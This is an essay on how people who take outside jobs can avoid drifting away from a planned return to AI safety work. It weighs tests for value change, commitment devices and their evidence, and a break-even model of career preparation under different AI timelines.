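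This suggests that a 22-year-old student who worries about AI may understand only part of why the problem matters, and may still be learning to care about it by reading, trying research and arguing with people who know more. If she spends five years in consulting and does none of these things, she could lose a value she had never fully acquired. But someone who takes a job in a hospital and works hard to understand what patients need could acquire a new value. On Callard's account, she would have taken an active part in that change, even if it led her away from AI safety.

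### Telling learning from drift

These arguments suggest three questions for someone who no longer wants to return.

Whether not returning is a mistake depends partly on whether the person changed her mind because of new evidence or only because of new surroundings. If it was evidence, she should be able to name the fact or argument that persuaded her, and people who still work on AI safety should find it worth answering. If nearly everyone who joins her firm comes to think that AI risk is exaggerated, her thinking so too is weak evidence about AI.

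She should ask the same question about her original view. In the discussion of Savoie's post, David Moss, who had interviewed EA members for a research project, distinguished people who had always been motivated by EA's ideas from those who joined because their friends had. He thought the second group was much more likely to drift when their social circle changed. If she began worrying about AI mainly because her friends did, her earlier opinion may deserve no more trust than her present one.

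**Would she have endorsed the process in advance?** Most people would accept changing their minds after reading good critics, or after trying research and finding they were bad at it. Few would accept changing their minds because they were too tired to read and their colleagues laughed at the subject. Harman gives the extreme example of a drug that makes people choose badly and feel happy about their choices. A change can pass this test even if the younger self would not have expected the conclusion.

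**Would she still endorse the change if pay, prestige and location were equal?** She can imagine being offered an AI safety job with the same salary and prestige as her present one, in the same city. If she would take it, she hasn't changed her mind about the work, although the pay, prestige or location of her present job may still justify staying. She can also imagine different return dates. Parfit describes how people plan to do something tedious for a later reward, then back out when the time comes. Someone who always wants to return in two years, but never this year, is probably putting off the sacrifice.

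Suppose Ruth joins a cybersecurity company for three years and plans to move into AI safety afterwards. She learns that very few people know how to protect old hospital equipment from attacks, while the research group she hoped to join has several equally good applicants for every job. She explains her reasons for staying in cybersecurity to two of the group's researchers, who find them convincing. At 22 she said she would go wherever she was most useful. She would now turn down the research job even if it matched her current salary. Ruth passes all three tests. She could still be wrong about the hospitals, because the tests only assess how she reached her conclusion.

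Owen joins a bank, also planning to stay three years. After six years, he says that AI risk is overblown, but he can't name an argument he hadn't heard as a student. He has read almost nothing about it since then, and his colleagues think the subject is silly. At 22, he asked a friend to warn him if this happened. When the friend asks whether he would take a safety job at his current salary, he immediately says yes. Owen fails all three tests, though AI risk could still be smaller than he used to think. He should look at the current evidence before he gives up on the plan.

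Now suppose Owen still thinks AI is dangerous but has a young daughter, and the only safety job he can get would keep him away most evenings. He has no new evidence about AI, but his love for his daughter doesn't depend on evidence. At 22 he would have welcomed becoming a father but not abandoning his plan, so he might have endorsed the process and rejected the result. He also can't set aside what he would give up by returning, because time with his daughter is what he has come to value. The tests can't show whether he is right to accept this outcome or his younger self would be right to regret it.

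Owen's choice also affects the people he planned to help, who would benefit from his help whichever self he identifies with. Deciding which Owen is the real one wouldn't settle the moral question of how far a parent may put his own child ahead of strangers. But he may not have to choose between the job and doing nothing. He could donate, or advise an AI policy group one afternoon a month, and both Owens might accept that.

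## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

Most of the safeguards discussed in EA come from two 2018 posts. In one, Savoie advised people to be cautious about deferring their impact and to set up commitment devices, which make a plan harder to abandon. Darius Meissner followed with seventeen suggestions, including writing letters to one's future self and looking after one's health. Meissner called them very tentative, said they rested largely on intuition, and warned that some could harm some people.

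Nobody seems to have tested any of these safeguards on people who plan to return to AI safety. Economists and psychologists have tested a few of them on smokers, savers and students, with mixed results. The safeguards also address different problems. Automatic donations don't reconnect someone who has lost touch with everyone in the field, and a monthly call with a mentor doesn't help with mortgage payments.

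### Staying in touch with the field

The simplest way to avoid losing contact is to schedule it, for example with a monthly call to someone who works on AI safety and one conference a year. West's interviewees suggested mentors, one-to-one meetings, and keeping people in a group's online activities after they move away. One reader of Meissner's post thought local organisers could schedule invitations to busy members the way flashcard software schedules revision, some every three months and others every six. Another reader objected that if someone has room for only one friend in EA, the organiser may crowd out a more useful contact.

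The evidence that contact helps is all observational. West cites one study in which current vegetarians were more likely than former ones to have joined a vegetarian group, and another in which Freedom Summer volunteers had stronger ties to other participants than applicants who withdrew. More committed people are more likely to join groups and make friends there, so neither finding shows that joining a group would have kept the people who left involved.

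A reader who left a charity job to train as a nurse practitioner described what can happen without such contact. They never took part in the active EA community in Boston, where they lived. Their classmates mostly wanted a comfortable life and a chance to help people. After separating from a partner who had understood their views, they began dating other professionals and thinking about spending more on their appearance. They also had large student loans, so salary would matter more in their first job than they would have liked. But they had kept EA in the back of their mind and now planned to get involved again, this time in person.

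A part-time project probably helps a planned return more than going to meetups does, because it also produces something to show an employer. Savoie argued that a degree mainly signals intelligence and hard work, which an organisation can see for itself after working with a volunteer for a few months. The same should apply to someone who has been away for three years, since a finished piece of research gives a hiring manager recent work to look at and a collaborator to ask about it.

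The main drawback of a project like this is the time it takes, about 250 hours a year at five hours a week. Some employers also restrict outside work. These projects are easy to drop when the main job gets busy, though a collaborator and a deadline should help. West's interviewees thought small grants worked better as commitment contracts than as income, presumably because someone who accepts a grant has promised another person a result.

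Meissner advised people looking for a partner to choose whoever makes them happiest, while giving some weight to shared values. Someone who already has a partner can't use that advice, but they can discuss the return date, the lower income and any move abroad before taking the outside job. This takes little effort, and the couple may discover that the plan was never realistic. It won't help much if they later separate or the partner's career changes.

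### Is it cult-like to keep like-minded company?

Advice to surround oneself with people who share one's values can sound cultish. One of Meissner's readers pointed out that evangelical Christians call value drift "backsliding" and use many of the same techniques against it. They encourage each other to join small Bible study groups, marry other Christians, read the Bible every morning and commit themselves publicly. They also take aside anyone who seems to be slipping, which the reader admitted could mean judging them. The reader had seen all of these techniques work, although some had undesirable side effects.

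Because these safeguards work, they would also keep someone committed to a mistaken belief. A consultant who discusses AI only with people who fear it may never hear the best reasons to think those people are wrong.

Meissner anticipated some of this, warning readers about groupthink, saying that people with similar values did not have to be EAs, and opposing shaming anyone who drifted away. Another reader suggested asking friends outside the movement for help. The reader, an atheist, would still worry if their most religious friend stopped going to church and felt indifferent about it, because the friend might be struggling. Similarly, a friend who thinks AI risk is exaggerated can still ask a consultant why she gave up a plan that used to matter to her.

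A third reader had followed many of the suggestions and reported that life felt better as a result. The main drawback was finding it harder to relate to people on more ordinary paths. The reader saw this as partly a benefit, because it led to more time with other people doing unusual things, but a critic could cite it as evidence of insularity.

In the discussion of Savoie's post, Denise Melchin said she would rather ask how to build environments that help people act on their values than how to lock people in, though she granted that the answers might be similar. One way to tell a supportive environment from lock-in is to ask what a person would lose by changing her mind. If her friends, housemates and employer all belong to the same movement, she could lose her friends, home and job, and that would make it hard for her to think clearly about leaving.

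This objection applies especially to public commitment. Meissner recommended it because people who have announced a plan expect to lose status if they abandon it, but they would expect the same loss even if they had a good reason to change course.

### Keeping money from becoming an obstacle

A spending cap is meant to stop a person's idea of an adequate income from rising with their pay. They choose an amount to live on and move everything above it out of their current account on payday. No one seems to have tested whether such caps hold for several years, and one weakness is that the person who set the cap can raise it.

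The evidence for automatic saving is better. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) summarises three earlier projects in which products with some element of commitment increased saving or investment. One was a bank account in the Philippines that allowed no withdrawals until the saver reached a goal. Another let farmers buy fertiliser for the next season at harvest time, while they had money. The third, Save More Tomorrow, asked employees to agree in advance to raise their retirement contributions. Employees could cancel with a single form, so a commitment may not need to be very strict to have an effect.

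Someone on a detour could copy this by arranging for most of each future pay rise to go straight into savings, since it is easier to do without money they have never got used to spending.

Savoie recommended automatic donations for a similar reason, and suggested asking an employer to send part of each paycheck to charity before the employee receives it. For people who don't yet know where to give, he recommended a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, even if the donor later wants to spend it on something else.

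But none of that money can pay a software engineer's rent while she looks for a job in AI safety. Anyone planning a return therefore needs a separate fund for the move, ideally in an account that takes some effort to withdraw from but is available in an emergency. It also helps to set the fund's target as a number of months of spending at the capped level. Otherwise the target can rise with every promotion, as it did for the corporate lawyer Hunter McCoy.

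### How well do if-then plans work?

People often postpone returning without deciding against it. One proposed remedy is an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". In theory, making the plan helps people notice X and links it to Y in memory, so they don't have to decide again when X happens.

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran. It covered 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, according to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*. Most of the comparison groups had also set the goal, so the 0.65 mostly measures what the plan added.

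Later estimates have mostly been lower. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* summarises a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reported behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 for objectively measured behaviour. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

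*A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) lists three earlier estimates of the plans' effect on healthy eating, which fell from 0.51 to 0.33 and then 0.26. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, reduced the last estimate to 0.12. In the paper's own analysis of 12 comparisons, people who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people who did not, a small gain relative to the official recommendation of at least five. Every study relied on what people said they ate.

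The table shows four of these estimates as success rates, assuming that half of the comparison group reach their goal and that outcomes are normally distributed.

| Estimate | *d* | Success rate with a plan, if 50% succeed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 94 studies | 0.65 | 74% |
| 373 recent comparisons with clear if-then plans, many from laboratories | 0.43 | 67% |
| Children's goals | 0.31 | 62% |
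| Healthy eating, corrected for publication bias | 0.12 | 55% |

These percentages don't predict how well career plans will work, since those plans also depend on employers and no diet study lasted longer than two years. An if-then plan is more likely to help with a single step, such as sending an application.

The wording of a plan may also matter. Melum and Martiny-Huenger do not count "going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" as an if-then plan, because it lacks a cue that the person will notice. By that standard, "I will apply for safety jobs in spring 2029" is not one either. A better example would be "If my manager offers me a promotion, I will call Maya before I answer." This plan takes a minute to write and applies at a moment when people often decide to stay longer. It could still fail if the person has forgotten it by then or has lost touch with Maya.

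### Deadlines and someone to answer to

A return date is more useful with a condition attached, such as "I will leave by December 2029 if I have a year's living costs saved." The condition should state what would justify staying longer. Meissner suggested that people write to their future selves and list the kinds of value change they would accept, so they can't easily invent a justification afterwards.

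Some evidence suggests that people want deadlines and benefit from them. Giné and colleagues describe an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework. The deadlines improved their work, although the students did not always choose the best dates. A career deadline is weaker because no one enforces it with a penalty such as a lower grade.

It helps to name someone who will ask about the plan, which takes an hour or two a year. In an experiment in Chile, people saved more when peers monitored their progress. The main weakness is that a friend may politely accept "one more year" every time, especially if the two of them never agreed on a standard for judging it.

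Applying before the planned date is probably the most useful part of the schedule. Hiring can take months, and someone who applies a year early can find out which skills she lacks while she still has a salary and time to learn them. Applying early also shows whether she can't get a job or has stopped wanting one. The drawbacks are the time it takes, some discouragement, and a small risk that her employer finds out.

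### Putting money at stake

Deposit contracts go further by making people forfeit money if they fail. Giné and colleagues tested one to help smokers quit, working with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached people they saw smoking in the street. The bank offered some of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank refunded those who passed and gave the other deposits to charity. Customers deposited an average of 550 pesos (about $11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

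Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up, and 66% of those failed to quit. Even so, the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

The effect also lasted. In a surprise test at 12 months, when people no longer had money at stake, those who had received the offer were an estimated 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, a relative increase of over a third. Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman advised it, but random assignment and urine tests make it hard for these interests to influence the result.

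It is less clear that the money caused the effect. Bank employees visited most customers every week to collect deposits, and J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials on poverty, notes that nobody knows how much these visits contributed. If the visits caused most of the effect, a friend who calls every month might be nearly as good as a financial penalty.

Another group of smokers was offered wallet-sized cards with unpleasant pictures of what smoking does to the body. Over 99% accepted the cards, but the cards had no effect on quitting. A year later, fewer than half of the smokers remembered the cards and knew where they were, and only about 5% said they still used them to manage cravings. This suggests that letters to one's future self and lists of motivational phrases may not work well either, since they are also easy to put away and forget.

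A deposit contract needs two changes before it could suit someone planning a return. Unlike a smoker who wants to quit, this person needs an employer to hire them, so the contract should depend on something they control, such as sending eight applications by June. The penalty would also be more effective if the money went to an organisation the person dislikes, because an altruist may not mind losing it to a charity, as in the bank's contract.

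### Do people stay longer if they try first?

Many people take the 10% Pledge as students with little income, so for them it is a commitment to give later. Many members stop logging donations, which suggests that the pledge doesn't guarantee giving. Meissner recommended it as a commitment device but acknowledged that it reduces flexibility and that an obligation can weaken some people's wish to give.

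Giving What We Can also offers a time-limited trial pledge. In its 2025 evaluation, it reports that people who take a trial pledge and then the 10% Pledge have much higher retention than the average 10% Pledge member. This was the main reason it more than doubled its estimate of a trial pledge's value, to $5,000.

The trial may well help people form a habit, but self-selection could produce the same result. According to Giving What We Can's records, only about 10% of the trial pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 have led to a 10% Pledge (490 people from 4,892 trial pledges). The people who continued had tried giving and decided to do it for life, while those who disliked it could stop without being counted as lost members of the 10% Pledge.

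Suppose 1,000 people are interested in giving. Of these, 300 are steady and have an 80% chance of still giving after five years, while 700 are hesitant and have a 20% chance. If they all took the 10% Pledge immediately, 380 (38%) would still be giving after five years. Now suppose they all take a trial pledge first, and 75 steady people and 35 hesitant people go on to the 10% Pledge. Of those 110, 67 (61%) would still be giving five years later. Retention would be much higher even though the trial had not changed anyone's chance of continuing to give.

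If the 2025 evaluation counted logged donations, as earlier ones did, that may have widened the measured gap, because people who have completed a trial pledge are more likely to know how to log donations and to be in the habit of doing so.

Giving What We Can could separate these explanations with an experiment. It could randomly invite people to start with either a trial pledge or the 10% Pledge, then compare the two groups, including everyone invited, even those who gave up during the trial or never signed anything.

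A trial would be useful to someone planning a career even if self-selection explains the whole result. An engineer who spends a month of unpaid leave on a safety project may discover that she dislikes research, and would then know not to build a three-year plan around it.

### Choosing skills that leave fewer ways out

Savoie also suggested gaining experience that makes it harder to work in a non-altruistic job. A student could take a degree in development economics instead of general economics, or work for prestigious nonprofits instead of other prestigious organisations. He compared this to keeping only healthy food in the house.

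He also recommended building skills in a job that already does some good. This works differently because it reduces the loss from non-return, and perhaps also makes non-return less likely. If someone spends three years improving hospital computer security and never moves to AI safety, the hospitals have still benefited.

There is no good evidence that narrow skills keep people in a field. The comparison of legal aid lawyers with lawyers at large firms can't show whether they do, because different kinds of people chose the two jobs.

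One objection is that flexibility is valuable. Someone may find at 26 that she is bad at research or that another problem is more urgent, and she will want skills she can use elsewhere. Meissner acknowledged this and referred readers to Benjamin Todd's arguments against locking in a career too early. Narrow skills also don't help someone who wants to return but can't find a job, and may leave her with fewer alternatives.

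A further worry is that AI may change the work itself. Someone who spends three years learning to test today's models by hand may find that AI systems do most of that testing by the time she applies. Suppose a general job leaves her with a 40% chance of returning and a specialised one with a 60% chance. Her work after returning will be worth 100 units, unless AI has taken over her speciality, in which case it will be worth 20. If *r* is the chance that the speciality keeps its value, the specialised job is better when

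0.6 × [100*r* + 20(1 − *r*)] > 0.4 × 100

This requires *r* to exceed about 58%. If the specialised job also did 5 units of good during the three years, *r* would only need to exceed 48%. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a large improvement in the chance of returning may not justify learning a skill that could soon be obsolete.

Technical skills that close off the alternatives are also hard to find in AI safety. Machine learning experience qualifies people for safety research, but equally well for highly paid jobs making AI more powerful. Knowledge of AI policy, a record of safety research and good contacts in the field are narrower. An engineer can acquire these alongside general skills, so she may not need to choose between the two. She could take a job that builds broadly useful skills and do one safety project a year, which would give safety employers a reason to hire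 her without making her completely dependent on them.

### A plan for three years away

Suppose the software engineer with the $300,000 salary starts her job in January 2027 and wants to join an AI safety nonprofit by the end of 2029. She takes home $230,000 a year, caps her spending at $90,000 and donates $30,000. She can save the remaining $110,000, which covers a year's living costs after about ten months. From then on, she can afford to make the move.

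In the table, "tested only elsewhere" means that researchers have tested something similar for another purpose, such as saving money or quitting smoking. No part of the plan counts as "tested", which would mean that someone had tried it on people planning to return to direct work.

| Part of the plan | What she does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Chooses computer security, which is useful in AI safety and many other fields | Untested |
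| Contact | Calls a mentor in AI safety every month and attends one conference a year | Untested |
| Trial | Completes one small safety project a year with a collaborator | Untested |
| Partner | Agrees on the date, the lower income and a possible move before she starts | Untested |
| Spending cap | Lives on $90,000 a year, adjusted only for inflation or a new child | Untested |
| Pay rises | Sends them to savings automatically | Tested only elsewhere |
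| Donations | Has $30,000 a year deducted before she can spend it | Tested only elsewhere, for saving |
| Moving fund | Keeps $90,000 in a separate account that is awkward to withdraw from | Tested only elsewhere |
| If-then plan | Calls her mentor before answering any offer of promotion | Tested only elsewhere |
| Yearly review | Meets the mentor and a friend who is sceptical about AI risk every December | Tested only elsewhere |
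| Applications | Sends eight between January and June 2029, or loses $4,000 | Tested only elsewhere |
| Exit condition | Leaves by 31 December 2029 unless a reason she wrote down in 2027 applies | Untested |

The $4,000 is about a fifth of her monthly take-home pay, similar to the share of income the smokers risked. A friend holds the money and checks that she has sent the applications. She includes the sceptical friend in the yearly review so that she has to defend the plan to someone who doesn't already agree with it.

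Before she starts, she writes down what would justify staying. New evidence about AI risk would count, and so would finding more useful work elsewhere, provided she would still prefer it at equal pay. Another grant of shares would not count. If she or her partner falls ill, she can postpone the date, but she has to set a new one at the same meeting.

If she has no offer by the end of 2029, she resigns and works full time on a safety project for up to six months while she continues to apply. If nobody hires her, she still has enough money to live on for six months while she looks for another job. This could be too risky for someone with dependants or a less secure profession, for whom unpaid leave or a part-time arrangement would be safer.

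She may not keep up all twelve parts for three years. If she drops most of them, she should still send the applications, because she is unlikely to get a job in AI safety without applying, however carefully she has saved.

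## How much should the risk of not returning count in a career plan?

Preparing outside AI safety uses up years that could have gone to direct work and adds a risk that the person never does any. A simple model shows how much better their later work has to be to make up for both.

### A break-even model

Suppose someone has *T* years left in which her work could affect how AI turns out. She can start direct work now, or spend the first *t* years preparing in an outside job. Each year outside carries an extra risk *d* that she never returns. If she returns, the preparation multiplies her yearly impact by *m*.

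Count each year of direct work as one unit. If she starts now, she produces *T* units. If she prepares first, she has a (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> chance of returning, and then works for *T* − *t* years worth *m* units each. Preparation therefore pays only if

*m* > *T* ÷ ((*T* − *t*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>)

People leave direct work too, so the model counts only the extra risk. Suppose 4% of people like her would leave direct work each year, while 9% would be lost in an outside job. After a year, 96 out of 100 would remain in the first case and 91 in the second. Since 91 ÷ 96 is about 0.95, *d* is about 5%.

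Nobody has measured *d* for people who plan to return to AI safety, so the rates in the table are only illustrations. All the cases assume four years of preparation.

| Useful years ahead (*T*) | Extra yearly risk (*d*) | Chance of returning | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 100% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 5% | 81% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12% | 60% | 1.9 |
| 8 | None | 100% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5% | 81% | 2.5 |
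| 8 | 12% | 60% | 3.3 |

In the second row, an 81% chance of working for 26 years gives an average of about 21 years, compared with 30 if she starts now. To make up the difference, each of the 21 years has to be worth about 1.4 times as much (30 ÷ 21).

A short horizon can matter more than drift. Someone with eight useful years left who is certain to return needs a multiplier of 2.0, slightly more than someone with 30 years left and a 40% chance of not returning. This is because four years away takes up half of the first person's time but less than a seventh of the second's.

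It is easy to overestimate *m* because people who go straight into direct work also improve. 80,000 Hours estimates that people's output rises two to five times as they advance in a career, which makes a multiplier of 2.5 look achievable. But if four years at a technology company would triple what someone can do, and four years at an AI safety nonprofit would double it, *m* is only 1.5.

Someone with a rough idea of *m* can rearrange the formula to find the chance of returning she needs, which is *T* ÷ ((*T* − *t*)*m*). If preparation would double her impact, she needs a 58% chance with 30 useful years, but with eight she has to be certain of returning. If it would triple her impact, she needs a 38% chance with 30 years and 67% with eight.

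### Changing the assumptions

The risk of not returning probably varies from year to year. For a detour of fixed length, only the cumulative risk matters. Yearly risks of 10%, 7%, 4% and 3% leave a 78% chance of returning, the same as a constant 6%. The pattern matters if someone considers staying four more years. Their chance of returning would fall to 69% if the risk stayed at 3%, but to 61% if it were 6% throughout. Dropout from the EA community probably slows with time, but the risk in an outside job could well rise as a person gets promoted and takes on a mortgage.

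The model also leaves out ordinary departures from direct work, which make later years less certain on either path. Todd estimates that 4.4% of the 2,000 or so most engaged EA members leave each year. At that rate, the break-even multiplier for 30 years and a 5% extra risk rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

Other changes make preparation look better. The formula gives no credit for anything useful that she does while she is outside, or afterwards if she never fully returns. Suppose that donations, side projects or part-time work make each of those years worth a fraction *u* of a year of direct work. Writing *S* for her chance of returning, the break-even multiplier becomes

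(*T* − *tu* − (*T* − *t*)(1 − *S*)*u*) ÷ ((*T* − *t*)*S*)

If *u* is a quarter, the four cases with drift fall from 1.4, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.3 to 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.8. A quarter would be far too high for Alice, who gives 1% of her income, and may be too low for a trader who gives away half of a large salary. In a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd argued that money can still achieve a lot in this field. He said METR had about 30 projects it wanted to do and enough staff for one or two of them over the next three months. But he thought people who can change career would do even more good by doing so.

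The first years of direct work may not be very productive either. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* points out that someone who skips a six-year doctorate often spends the first couple of years on another path learning the basics. If her first two years of direct work would be half as productive as the rest, and an outside job would teach her the same basics, the multiplier for eight years and a 5% risk falls from 2.5 to 2.1.

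The comparison changes most for someone who can't yet get a direct job. If she would spend two years applying before anyone hired her, starting now gives her six useful years instead of eight, and the same multiplier falls to 1.8. If nobody would ever hire her without more preparation, she loses nothing by preparing, and should ask which kind of preparation is most likely to get her hired. Todd advises people who get no offers to spend one or two years learning a useful skill, which could be at a startup, in government or while working on a different problem.

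### How advisers weigh the risk

Savoie, who warned against very long periods of preparation, put the most weight on drift. He estimated that about half of the people he tracked had drifted within five years, which implies about 13% a year. At that rate, someone with 30 useful years who follows the eight-year plan he gives as an example has a 33% chance of returning and needs a multiplier of 4.1. If the extra risk were 5% a year instead, she would need only 2.1. The 13% is almost certainly too high for *d*, because it includes people who only reduced their involvement and people who would have drifted in any job.

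Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, made the opposite case in *The career and the community* (2019). He accepted that value drift was a serious concern, but thought most EA members should spend their first few years building career capital, usually outside EA organisations. He argued that new graduates do little good at first and may take six months to two years to become worth the time their managers spend on them. He also argued that the best mentors for most skills work outside EA organisations, and that people who spread out into different industries make contacts the community lacks. A few of them may discover that they could reach a very senior position. Ngo thought it plausible, though he was very uncertain, that this experience would make many people over ten times as valuable in direct work as they would have been straight after graduating.

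If preparation multiplied impact by ten, even Savoie's rate of drift would be a minor objection. But Ngo was comparing an experienced person with a new graduate, and the model requires a comparison with someone who has spent the same years in direct work. An 80,000 Hours adviser replied that targeted experience usually gets people further, and suggested asking which option would leave a person more advanced in an important career five to ten years later. Much of the disagreement is therefore about *m*, and better data on drift would not resolve it.

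Todd's own career illustrates how *m* can be below one. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), he recalls turning down a job in finance to run 80,000 Hours, without considering career capital. He later concluded that running a charity had given him more of it than finance would have. He also said many readers had misunderstood the organisation's advice and thought consulting was usually the best way to start.

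In a critique of EA career advice, Adekoya, Tan and B argue that the risk of drifting while building career capital is significant and underemphasised. Even a low rate of drift, they argue, could lose much of the community's impact if a few exceptional people account for most of it. They add that it is hard to judge when to switch back, so people may do it late or never. A late return matters more for people with fewer useful years left. At a 5% risk of not returning per year, extending a detour from four years to six raises the break-even multiplier from 1.4 to 1.7 for someone with 30 useful years, and from 2.5 to 5.4 for someone with eight.

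The current 80,000 Hours guide tells people to ask how long their time horizon is and how much more career capital the detour would give them than the directly useful job. These questions cover *T* and *m*, but the guide puts no number on drift. It advises people to manage drift by staying involved, through attending conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of their income. A small risk can still decide a close case. In the guide's own example, where one year of preparation makes the next four 30% more productive, the gain disappears if *d* is above about 4%.

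*Rethink epistemic standards before giving that advice* objects to confident career advice based on "vibes and selective examples". It notes that one person may have an unusually easy way to build career capital, while another has an unusually good chance to do direct work now. This objection seems right because plausible inputs to the model give break-even multipliers from just over 1 to more than 5. A general rule about whether to prepare first will therefore be wrong for many people.

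### If transformative AI may be near

The case for hurrying has become stronger as AI timelines have shortened. Qureshi, introducing Todd's May 2026 interview, reports that some leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance of AI starting to automate AI research that year, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. AI systems that design their successors could speed up progress sharply and leave little time for anyone still preparing.

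In the interview, Todd described an argument for planning as if the shortest timeline were true. If powerful AI arrives soon, the world will be least prepared for it and few people will be working on the problem, so each person's work will matter more. If it doesn't arrive soon, they can still do something else later. He then gave the opposing argument. A student who starts university now might not have graduated by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concluded that most people should plan for a timeline somewhat longer than the shortest one, but that established professionals can focus on the shortest because they have less to gain from more preparation.

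Todd's example supports patience more than it supports leaving the field. Unlike ten years in corporate law, ten years in government could be direct work on AI policy, with useful results along the way and colleagues who discuss the subject.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview from May 2026, Todd says a person's time horizon need not end when AI matches human abilities, because the period when she can have the most impact may include the years just afterwards. He suggests that everyone plan over at least five or ten years. He also says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive is made up in four or five years, and so makes sense even with a five-year horizon. Under the model, five years is slightly too short, because four years at 1.2 units a year give 4.8 units, compared with 5 from working all five years without the training. She would need six years,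 including the training year, to make up the difference, or just over eight with a 5% risk of not returning.

Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, makes the fullest case for work that takes years to pay off in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals and that double the speed of scientific progress. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after considering them. He grants that AI safety is probably more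 neglected now than it will be later, which makes work done today more valuable. This sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

Someone who spends five years preparing outside AI safety can use that preparation only if there is still time afterwards and she returns to the field. Suppose there is an 80% chance that there is still time, and a 77% chance that she returns, based on a 5% risk each year that she drifts away. She then has about a 62% chance of using her preparation.

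People who are unsure about timelines can put several horizons into the model. Suppose someone thinks she has a 20% chance of three useful years left, a 40% chance of ten and a 40% chance of 30. Starting now gives her 16.6 useful years on average. Returning after four years gives her 12.8, because she gets nothing in the shortest case. The break-even multiplier is then 1.6 if *d* is 5% and 2.2 if it is 12%. These are close to the results for a 30-year horizon, because most of the expected useful years come from the 30-year case.

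If each of the next four years is worth three times as much as a later year, the multipliers rise to 2.3 and 3.2. Someone who thinks the important decisions about AI will come before 2031 should therefore be very reluctant to spend those years elsewhere, even if she is sure of her own commitment. In its guide, 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, and advises people to get into a good position before then. It adds that people who build a movement should start early because their results compound, while in alignment research the total work done before human-level AI arrives matters most.

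A short horizon is a much stronger argument against long preparation than against preparation in general. With eight useful years and a 5% annual risk of not returning, the break-even multiplier is 1.2 for one year of preparation, 1.5 for two and 2.5 for four. A software engineer could plausibly become 20% more useful by spending a year on machine learning. It would be much harder to show that four years in an unrelated job would make her two and a half times as useful as four years in the field would.
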